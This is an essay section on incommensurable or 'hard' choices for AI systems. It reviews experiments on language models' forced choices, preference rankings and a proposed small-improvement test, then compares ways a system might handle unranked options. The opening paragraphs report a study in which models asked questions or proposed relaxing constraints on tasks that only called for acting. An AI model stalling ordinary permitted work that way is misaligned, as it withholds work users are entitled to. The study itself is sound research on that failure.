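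Newer models can also be too cautious. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act*, built 4,320 tasks about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching partners. In each one the model had to act, ask a question about someone's preferences or the group's objective, or propose changing a constraint that made the request impossible. If a group's preferences are partly unknown, for example, the model should ask about them only if the answer could change which apartment is best, and otherwise choose the best apartment.

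GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.6 percent of tasks. Half of the tasks called for simply acting, and 303 of its 321 errors came in those tasks. Its error rate was 14 percent on them and under 1 percent on tasks where it should have asked or changed a constraint. Claude 5 Sonnet also made most of its errors, 468 of 551, in tasks that called for action.

Li and colleagues offered the models the options of asking and of changing a constraint, whereas Hosseini and colleagues' basic questions did not mention that an answer might be missing. Their results therefore don't establish that language models have moved from overconfidence to excessive caution. Results also depended heavily on the exact instructions. On 540 pairs of similar tasks, one calling for action and the other not, GPT-6 Astra got both right in 77 percent of pairs, and in 98 percent when the prompt spelled out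 what each response had to contain.

Li and colleagues use a rule similar to the unanimity rule for weightings: the model should act when some action is acceptable under every admissible preference or objective. But the tasks specify which preferences and objectives are admissible, so the model need not judge which weightings of honesty and kindness are reasonable. The tasks also rely on questions getting useful answers, whereas a guest who asks the friend which of two replies would be better might hear that neither is better.

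### Experiments that force a choice

Many other studies make the model choose between two options and allow no third answer. An early one, *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024), tested 20 models that newer ones have since replaced. Two language models wrote its 1,730 dilemmas, in which both actions serve a value. In one, a woman must decide whether to keep her brother's affair secret from his wife, which sets truth against loyalty. Each of the 20 models chose an action under four versions of the question.

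Their figures for which value the models favoured cover only the dilemmas in which a model chose the same action in all four versions. In these, models chose truth over loyalty 93 percent of the time and mercy over justice 68 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most stable model, gave the same answer to all four versions in 83 percent of dilemmas. The excluded dilemmas, in which a model's answer changed between versions, are the first place to look for choices that are hard for a model, although a model can also change its answer because it misread the question.

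The same experiment gives some evidence that the stable choices were firm. The researchers added a bad outcome to the action a model had chosen and a good outcome to the other one, and GPT-4o changed its choice in only 5.6 percent of dilemmas. Someone who found two actions incommensurable would probably switch if the other action became much better. GPT-4o rarely switched even though the changes were meant to matter, which fits a fixed preference for one value better than indecision.

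Reports that language models have "complete" preferences need careful reading. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk, and to answer with only the letter A or B. They tested several axioms of rational choice, including completeness, which they measured as the probability that the model's answer is A or B. Scores ran from 0.758 for Llama 3.1 70B to 1.000 for several other models.

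A model would get a perfect score if it always named one of the two investments, even if it found every pair impossible to rank, and it would lose points for answering "neither". The measure is a reasonable way to check that a model follows the format, which an economist needs to do before estimating its attitude to risk, but it does not test whether the model regards some options as unrankable.

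The same restriction applies to studies that fit a single scale of value to a language model's choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) names *Utility Engineering* (Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) as a direct example. *Utility Engineering* fits a Thurstonian model, which gives each option a score and explains inconsistent choices as random noise around the scores. Such scores always rank every pair, so even a close fit would show only that the language model's choices follow a ranking when it must choose. It would not show that the language model would call one option better if it could say that neither is.

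### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise around one ranking is enough to explain such choices. They gave seven open-weight models every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. In the first three, the models chose the funnier joke, the US city with more inhabitants, and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. In the fourth, taken from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars, they chose which of two people a runaway car should hit.

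The models compared each pair repeatedly, in both orders and under four wordings. The program discarded any answer that did not name one of the two items, including refusals. Similarly, the original human raters of the jokes could answer "neither funnier," but Chawla and colleagues kept only the definite answers.

In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. Random noise can produce a few such cycles, but not every pattern of choices. Suppose each item has one score and the noise is of the same kind for all items. Then a model that picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. This condition is called *strong stochastic transitivity*.

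Chawla and colleagues compared how far the choices broke the condition with how far noise around a single ranking would break it. The choices broke it by more than noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and task, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. The excess over noise varied enormously. For Qwen 3.6 35B, it was about 0.09 on the Moral Machine and 0.0002 on city populations.

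They then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five rankings, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. The fitted model also allows the language model to answer sometimes as if by flipping a coin. The table gives the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking produces every answer and 2 if two rankings each produce half. An asterisk marks estimates that the fitting procedure did not reach reliably.

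| | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| People | 2.57 | | | |

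On the Moral Machine, it took more than one ranking to describe the choices of six of the seven language models, and of people. A ranking that favors sparing children and pregnant women accounted for 59 percent of the human comparisons, and one that favors sparing doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal accounted for 26 percent. One ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, and it resembled the more common human ranking. On pairs left out of the fitting, several rankings usually predicted choices at least as well as one, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives.

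A split among these rankings does not by itself show that the options are incommensurable, although the rankings resemble the members of Hájek and Rabinowicz's jury. Four of the seven models also needed several rankings for half-lives, which physicists have measured for each isotope. City populations gave similar results. The main ranking for DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the country's nineteenth largest city, 41st among the 50 cities. Two of its other rankings, which together produced 41 percent of its answers, put Denver third.

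Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They interpret the several rankings on moral questions as a plurality of values, which may be right, but the choices alone do not show it. A model that is confused about how much a criminal record should count would produce the same pattern as one that has two coherent moral outlooks. Chawla and colleagues add that their method cannot fully separate several rankings from noise that affects related items together, and that they have not checked the rankings against the models' reasoning or internal activity. On simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five, so the largest numbers in the table are the least reliable.

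A count of 1 is also hard to interpret. Gemma 4 31B may have a settled view about whom the car should hit, or training may have taught it to pick one side of a question that it would call unanswerable if it could.

### A small improvement test for models

A researcher could run the small improvement test on a model with the four answers to the friend: the kind A, the slightly kinder A+, the frank B and the slightly franker B+. The steps would be:

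1. In separate conversations, ask whether A is better than B and whether B is better than A. Continue if the model says no to both.
2. Ask whether A+ is better than A. The model has to notice the improvement, or the rest of the test is worthless.
3. Ask whether A+ is better than B.
4. Ask whether a much better version of A, which is just as kind and nearly as frank as B, is better than B.

The last question catches a model that declines to compare whenever two options differ in kind. Without it, such a model would pass.

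| How the model treats A and B | Is A+ better than A? | Is A+ better than B? | Is a much better A better than B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As equally good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| As unranked | Yes | No | Yes |
| As impossible to compare because they differ in kind | Yes | No | No |
| As too close for it to notice small differences | No | No | Yes |
| As ranked in a way it does not know | Yes | No | Yes |

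A model that ranks options by a single score can sometimes pass these four steps if it cannot tell close scores apart. Also asking whether B+ is better than A rules this out.

Buchanan and Foster offered models 170 pairs of identical investments, and several models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B, almost always chose the option in the same position. Position can determine a model's choice when it has no other basis for choosing. A researcher who presented the options in only one order could mistake this for a preference, and one who averaged both orders could mistake it for a balanced judgment. Buchanan and Foster swapped the labels and used the difference between the two results to remove the effect of position.

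They also ran something close to a small improvement test. They changed an investment step by step, from a version that a model ranked below a fixed alternative to a version that it ranked above, and checked that the model's choice switched along the way. It did for all 12 models. They count the switching point as indifference, as their theory requires. Slightly improving each investment at that point would show whether the models treat it as a tie or as part of a region in which neither investment is better.

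One can also run the test with forced choices by counting how often a model picks each option. A model whose weight on kindness varied between 0.4 and 0.6, as the guest's did, would pick A over B half the time, A+ over A every time, and A+ over B 65 percent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A+ over B every time. This shortfall is the small improvement test's pattern expressed in frequencies, and Chawla and colleagues measured violations of this kind. They found them for half-lives as well as for moral choices, so the forced-choice version does not separate unranked options from facts that a model is unsure of.

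Wang holds that this limit is general, and that only conceptual and normative reflection can distinguish incommensurability from equality and uncertainty. He reviewed several groups of studies that treat language models as decision-makers and concluded that none would show that a model can identify options as incommensurable. The economic studies assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent. The studies of moral dilemmas look for conflicts between principles, which can occur even when the choice is easy.

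His claim is correct about choices, as the table's second and last rows show, but it is a weaker objection to a test that asks for judgments. Chang's case against ignorance relied on what her drinker and her committee could say about their own position, and a researcher can ask a model similar things. The researcher could run the same four steps on pairs of isotopes that the model cannot rank, and ask in every case what further information would settle the question. A measurement would settle it for two isotopes, but if Raz or Chang is right, the question about two careers would remain unsettled even with all the facts.

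Such answers would still be weaker evidence than a person's. Wang argues that a language model giving a verdict is predicting text in the role of someone weighing real options, without weighing any itself. The example of the lawyer and the clarinettist may also be in the model's training data, so the test would need unfamiliar pairs. If the model passed the test with those pairs, it would show that it can predict which choices people would find hard, which is what a system needs to flag them.

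Wang grants that this kind of labelling is possible in theory but doubts that it will work in practice. He points out that few people have the concept of incommensurability, so adding it to a survey as an answer would produce unreliable training data, and leaving the labels to a few experts would not represent everyone else. This is a serious obstacle to training a model on such labels but a smaller one to testing a model, because the questions in the four steps are only about whether one option is better than another, and respondents can answer them without the concept. A failed test would also be easy to interpret, because a model that says neither A nor B is better, and then always rates A+ above B, has been treating A and B as equal or very nearly so.

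## What a system should do when the considerations do not settle the matter

When a system has compared two options under every acceptable weighting and neither is better under all of them, it can hand the choice to a person, describe the conflict without choosing, pick one of the options, or follow a rule that somebody settled beforehand. How well each of these works depends on the time available. A wedding guest who asks an AI assistant whether to give a friend the kind answer or the frank one can think about it for an hour. When a fox runs in front of a self-driving car, the car has about a second to swerve, at a slight risk to the passenger, or to brake in its lane and probably hit the fox.

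### Handing the choice to a person

*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman 2021) argues that machines cannot make hard choices. Developers train AI systems with an objective function, which sums up everything good and bad about a result in one number so that a program can compare results. Goodman accepts Chang's view that some options are on a par, and one number cannot express that relation. He concludes that AI cannot and should not settle some choices.

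This conclusion is too broad. A set of utility functions is also mathematical, and it leaves some options unranked, so parity rules out designs that use a single utility function, not AI in general. Goodman also has an argument about what people do when they face hard choices, and it would hold even if a system recognised those choices perfectly.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang distinguishes *given* reasons, which come from the facts or from a person's desires, from reasons that people create. When the given reasons for two options are on a par, she thinks a person can create a new reason by committing to some feature of one option. Someone choosing between law and philosophy can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and may then have most reason to become a philosopher. A critic could object that this counts the excitement twice, which was Chang's own complaint about Raz's appeal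 to desire. She answers that the same fact can give two reasons if they have different sources. In this case, one reason comes from the facts about the career and the other from the person's will.

Unlike a promise, a commitment doesn't need anyone else to receive it, and a person can give it up a moment later. Given reasons limit which reasons a commitment can create, so nobody can gain a reason to maim someone by committing to it. People can also *drift* instead of committing, for example by taking the legal career because it is the safest or would please their parents, and Chang counts drifting as rational too.

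The guest could therefore commit to being frank with this friend, and would then have most reason to tell the truth. An assistant could describe both sides, but on Chang's view it could not make the commitment. In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (2021), Chang objects that AI designers assume a common unit for values, leave no room for parity, and treat values as already there to be discovered. Goodman applies the last objection to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines learn what people value by observing their choices. If the guest creates a reason by choosing, no record of earlier choices contains it.

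Goodman also cites psychological research in which people's preferences changed depending on how researchers asked about them, for instance whether they had to choose between things or put a price on each. This suggests that people often lack settled preferences, but it doesn't show that choosing creates reasons, since the changes could be mistakes.

In February 2026, Ruth Chang told Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, that models need to recognise hard choices and present them to people. The interviewer suggested that a system without this ability would go wrong only in the hard cases. Chang replied with the example of well-meaning parents who decide their child's career and marriage. Their choices may not be bad, but the child doesn't get to shape their own life.

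If two options really are on a par, a system that picks one has not picked the worse one, but the person loses the chance to commit to an option themselves. That chance matters more when choosing a career than when choosing a remark for a wedding. Someone who always accepts the system's pick is close to drifting, which Chang considers permissible but regrettable.

Chang thinks that if developers cannot build systems that respect human values, AI should make none of our decisions, including whether a car swerves for a fox. But a human driver with a second to react does not commit to anything either. Wang points out that a car that returned every hard choice to its driver would defeat its own purpose and could be dangerous.

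### Committing in advance

A person could commit before the car sets off, but Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, doubt that this would help. They agree that robots have no will with which to create reasons. A delivery robot could phone its user for a commitment at each hard choice, but it would then no longer be fully autonomous.

Designers could instead program the robot always to choose option P over option R, although the two are on a par. Laitinen and Sahlgren object that the robot then does not recognise the choice as hard, and that it may face a new hard choice between P and R+, a slightly improved version of R.

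This last problem depends on how general the instruction is. In the wedding example, any weight on kindness from 0.4 to 0.6 was acceptable. Designers could tell the assistant to choose the kinder answer whenever these weights leave two answers unranked. The kind answer A would then lose only to a franker answer that beats it throughout the range, even at 0.6, the weight that favours A most. So, apart from exact ties, an instruction this general gives the same results as fixing the weight at 0.6, and no pairs of kind and frank answers remain unranked.

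Laitinen and Sahlgren also question whether designers have the authority to commit for other people. Someone who builds a faulty voting machine has power over the result without exercising the voters' right to decide it. Users have a better claim to decide when the decision mainly affects them. The guest can reasonably set the assistant to favour frankness in the guest's own messages, but a setting for the car would also affect other drivers and pedestrians. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that these people should perhaps have a say.

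### Describing the conflict without a verdict

The assistant could tell the guest that honesty counts against the lie, that the friend's feelings count for it, and that reasonable people could weigh them either way. This works well when the assistant is advising the person who has to decide. But if the friend asks the assistant directly how the speech went, "there are considerations on both sides" comes close to saying that it was dull. The car has no equivalent option, because whatever it does while undecided, such as continuing in its lane, is a choice.

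A system that reports conflicts also has to recognise which ones are real. Laitinen and Sahlgren think parity makes this much harder because it is not transitive. They conclude that training data would have to record parity for every pair of options. A range of weights avoids much of this work. Once somebody supplies the range, it leaves the right pairs of wedding answers unranked without a record for each pair.

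The opposite danger is false balance, in which a system invents a reason for the other side of a one-sided question. To test Kaleido for this, Sorensen and colleagues wrote 20 situations, ten bad and ten good, for which they could think of no reasonable consideration on the other side. Kaleido produced no supporting considerations for the bad actions and no opposing ones for the good actions.

Sorensen and colleagues call this limited evidence. Even if the 20 situations were a random sample, a system that failed 14 percent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of passing all of them. The situations were also extreme by design. Many everyday questions have only one weak consideration on one side, and the test doesn't show whether Kaleido would present such a question as balanced.

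One of Kaleido's published outputs suggests that it can report a conflict where none exists. For "Driving at the maximum speed of the road", it lists efficiency in support and, among the considerations against, law-abiding behaviour and a duty to follow traffic laws. If the phrase means the speed limit, driving at that speed breaks no law.

A choice can be easy even when there are considerations on both sides. Wang describes a choice between arriving slightly earlier with a 50 percent chance of killing a pedestrian and arriving slightly later with everyone safe. Speed counts in favour of the first option, but no sensible weighting favours it overall. A system should therefore report a hard choice only when different sensible weightings favour different options. The language models tested so far often miss hard choices or report them where there are none.

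### Picking an option anyway

A system that has to act could use one fixed weighting, choose at random, or accept any option that is best under some acceptable weighting. The last rule only narrows the list, so the system still needs a way to choose among the remaining options.

Drawing lots is controversial. In *Hard Choices*, Chang calls it irrational to flip a coin between two careers that are on a par. Wang agrees that a coin toss often seems wrong for a choice as serious as the one Sartre's student faced, but finds it perfectly appropriate for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. The guest's choice is more like the choice of holiday. Wang adds that randomising takes little time or effort and may be fairer.

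The difference between a lottery and a fixed weighting is clearer when many people use the same system. If a million guests ask an assistant to choose between a kind lie and the truth, and it puts a weight of 0.6 on kindness, it will choose the lie for all of them. A fair lottery would choose it for about half. Neither method picks a worse option in any single case, but the fixed weighting pushes everyone toward the same behavior. The lottery treats guests in the same position differently, and a guest who asks twice may get two different answers.

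Choosing by lot can also score higher on average than a compromise. In the earlier example, the compromise answer scored 5.7 for kindness and 4.7 for honesty. A coin toss between A and B averages 6 for kindness and 5 for honesty, so its expected total is 0.3 higher at every weight. A guest might still prefer the compromise, because it never produces a very unkind or very misleading answer. Expected totals leave out this wish to avoid a bad outcome on either value.

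A self-driving car that chooses at random between unranked paths needs to remember its choice. According to Wang, the car's planning module selects a path at every time step. If it does so ten times a second, and tosses a coin each time while swerving and braking stay unranked, the chance that all ten tosses in a second agree is 1 in 512. Otherwise the car switches between the two paths, which may be worse than following either. It should choose at random once and keep to that path until the other becomes better on every acceptable weighting. People trying to avoid a money pump similarly need to remember what they have already turned down.

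### The sweetened prize

Rules for unranked options can give different results when the chooser doesn't know which option is which. Caspar Hare's "Take the Sugar" (2010) raised this puzzle. In a version with the wedding answers, someone writes the kind answer on one card and the frank answer on another, tosses a coin to decide which card goes on the left, and then slightly improves the answer on the right. The guest knows all this but cannot see the cards, and must give one to the friend.

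| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left card | A (kind) | B (frank) |
| Right card | B+ (slightly franker) | A+ (slightly kinder) |

One line of reasoning favours the right card. Both cards have the same chance of containing a kind answer and the same chance of containing a frank one, and whichever kind of answer the guest gets, it is slightly better if it comes from the right. The expected totals agree:

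| Weight on kindness | Left card | Right card |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.40 | 5.65 |
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 5.75 |
| 0.6 | 5.60 | 5.85 |

But there is also an argument that the guest may take either card. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between A and B+. If it landed tails, the choice is between B and A+. The two options are unranked in both cases, so someone who looked at the cards would find neither better. It seems odd that the guest must take the right card when they already know that looking at the cards would remove the requirement.

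Hare's answer is to take the improved prize. A system that calculates expected totals before comparing them at each acceptable weight gives the same answer. The left card is not best on any weighting, so even the rule that accepts any option that is best on some weighting excludes it. A fixed weighting also selects the right card. A system that compares the cards separately for heads and for tails, and draws lots whenever they are unranked, takes the left card half the time.

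The argument for the right card seems stronger. The guest does not have to choose between kindness and honesty, as someone who had seen the cards would, because both cards offer the same chance of each. Over many such choices, always taking the right card also produces about as many kind and frank answers as always taking the left, and every one of them is a little better. A car rarely knows exactly what will happen, so it should compare its paths across all their possible outcomes before it concludes that they are unranked.

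### One score as a published policy

Someone has to decide how far a donated liver may travel. Offering livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but the organ spends longer without a blood supply, and transport costs more. One policy in a 2020 study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, which Wang discusses, ranks every patient in the country by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance.

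In an invented example, one patient has an urgency of 36 and is 200 miles away, and another has an urgency of 30 and is in the hospital where the donor died. If each mile subtracts 0.02 points, the distant patient scores 32 and gets the liver. If each mile subtracts 0.04 points, the distant patient scores 28 and the nearby patient gets it.

Once the penalty is fixed, each liver goes to exactly one recipient without delay. Bertsimas and colleagues recorded how each policy affected deaths, regional equality, transport distance and the severity of the cases treated, but left the choice of policy to policymakers.

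People with the authority to make the hard choice then make it once, when there is time to discuss it. Goodman proposes a similar arrangement for fairness in hiring. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed that, in general, no algorithm can meet three natural conditions of fairness at once, even approximately. A score of 70 percent should mean a 70 percent chance of being a good candidate, for women and men alike. The average score of good candidates should be the same for women and men, and so should the average score of poor candidates. Goodman concludes that such conceptions of fairness are on a par, and that people must commit to one before they build it into a system.

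He moves too quickly from conflict to parity, since two conditions can conflict even if one is clearly more important for a particular job. But his advice does not depend on that step, because the people who select a definition should have to defend it even if it is better than the others.

Engineers tune a car's weights in test scenarios without publishing them. If they published the weights and their effects on passengers and pedestrians, other people could object. The assistant's developer could likewise announce that the assistant leans toward frankness in close cases, and guests who disagree could take that into account.

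A published policy still produces exact verdicts, and these can mislead. The hospital can tell the nearby patient that the rule placed someone else first, but it should not say that the other patient had a stronger claim. A system could also record each decision that a different acceptable weighting would have reversed. The car could do this without delaying its decisions, and its developers would later learn which of its choices had been close.

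### What it costs to ignore hard choices

Wang names three problems with building agents that cannot recognise hard choices. The blockage problem is the lack of correct weights, the untrustworthiness problem is people's distrust of such agents, and the unreliability problem is that choices give poor evidence about values. A published policy helps with these problems to different degrees.

A few theories avoid the blockage problem, such as pure utilitarianism and John Rawls's theory, which puts its principles in a strict order. For the others, Wang's point is strongest when designers claim to have found the right weights. It is weaker against a committee choosing a policy, which needs only weights it can defend.

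Publishing the weights might also reduce distrust, since people could see that nobody thought the choice was easy. A policy that people choose openly does not depend on data about past choices, which can be unreliable, but a system that learns its weights from such data still does.

Wang grants that blaming AI alone would be a double standard, since older software ranked options in the same way. But AI agents have more general tasks and less direct supervision, so the blockage problem matters more for them. He also thinks that systems for financial trading, medicine and war, like cars, may have to choose too quickly to pause. He would pay most attention to infrequent or slow choices, which include the guest's question but not the fox.

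### Norms for a role

If preferences are an unreliable guide, developers could start from norms instead. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise aligning AI with a reward function that represents people's preferences. They think learning such a function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other. For other tasks, they think an AI system should follow norms that fit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these norms.

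Wang objects that the norms for a role can conflict too. An assistant may have to be both honest and considerate, and so face the same problem as the guest. Wang also thinks that relying on norms gives experts more influence and ordinary people less, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all stakeholders to take part.

The first objection is right, but norms can still settle some choices that weights leave open. Suppose the agreed norms forbid an assistant to deceive the person it is talking to. If the friend asks it directly about the speech, the assistant may not tell the kind lie, even if kindness and honesty are on a par in general. If the guest asks it for advice, the norm does not settle the matter, because the guest would be the one telling the lie. A rule that a car brakes in its lane unless a person is in danger would settle the case of the fox, but not how to divide risk between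 a cyclist and a passenger.

### Could a system settle a hard choice itself?

Wang calls the last difficulty the Resolution Problem. He says a person *resolves* a hard choice by going from having no preference to having one through deliberation. Tossing a coin or adding a weighting selects an option but does not resolve the choice. Wang thinks that a person who resolves a serious hard choice changes in the process, as Sartre's student would if he came to see himself as someone who fights. He knows of no technology that lets an AI agent revise its objectives in a similar way. Some systems do modify their own reward models, but only within a learning process that people designed for human purposes.

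He is also unsure that anyone should build such a system. An agent that can change its objectives might adopt ones that people reject, and its decisions would be harder to explain. People may also want to make some trade-offs between values themselves, even if a machine could.

Wang's main reason for having AI agents resolve hard choices themselves is accountability. Drawing lots breaks the link between an agent's internal states and its actions, so it is hard to hold the agent responsible for the result. If AI agents should answer for their hard choices, they have to resolve them. Wang admits that this condition may not hold, since most philosophers seem to doubt that AI agents can be accountable at all. He lists gains and risks to weigh but does not take a side.

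The case for building such agents looks weak for now. When a car draws lots, the company that programmed it to do so can answer for that decision, just as policymakers can answer for the penalty in a liver policy. The assistant does not need its own preference about the wedding speech either, because the guest has to live with what the friend hears. The case would be stronger for an agent that had to make serious, unforeseen choices with nobody to ask and no agreed policy to follow.
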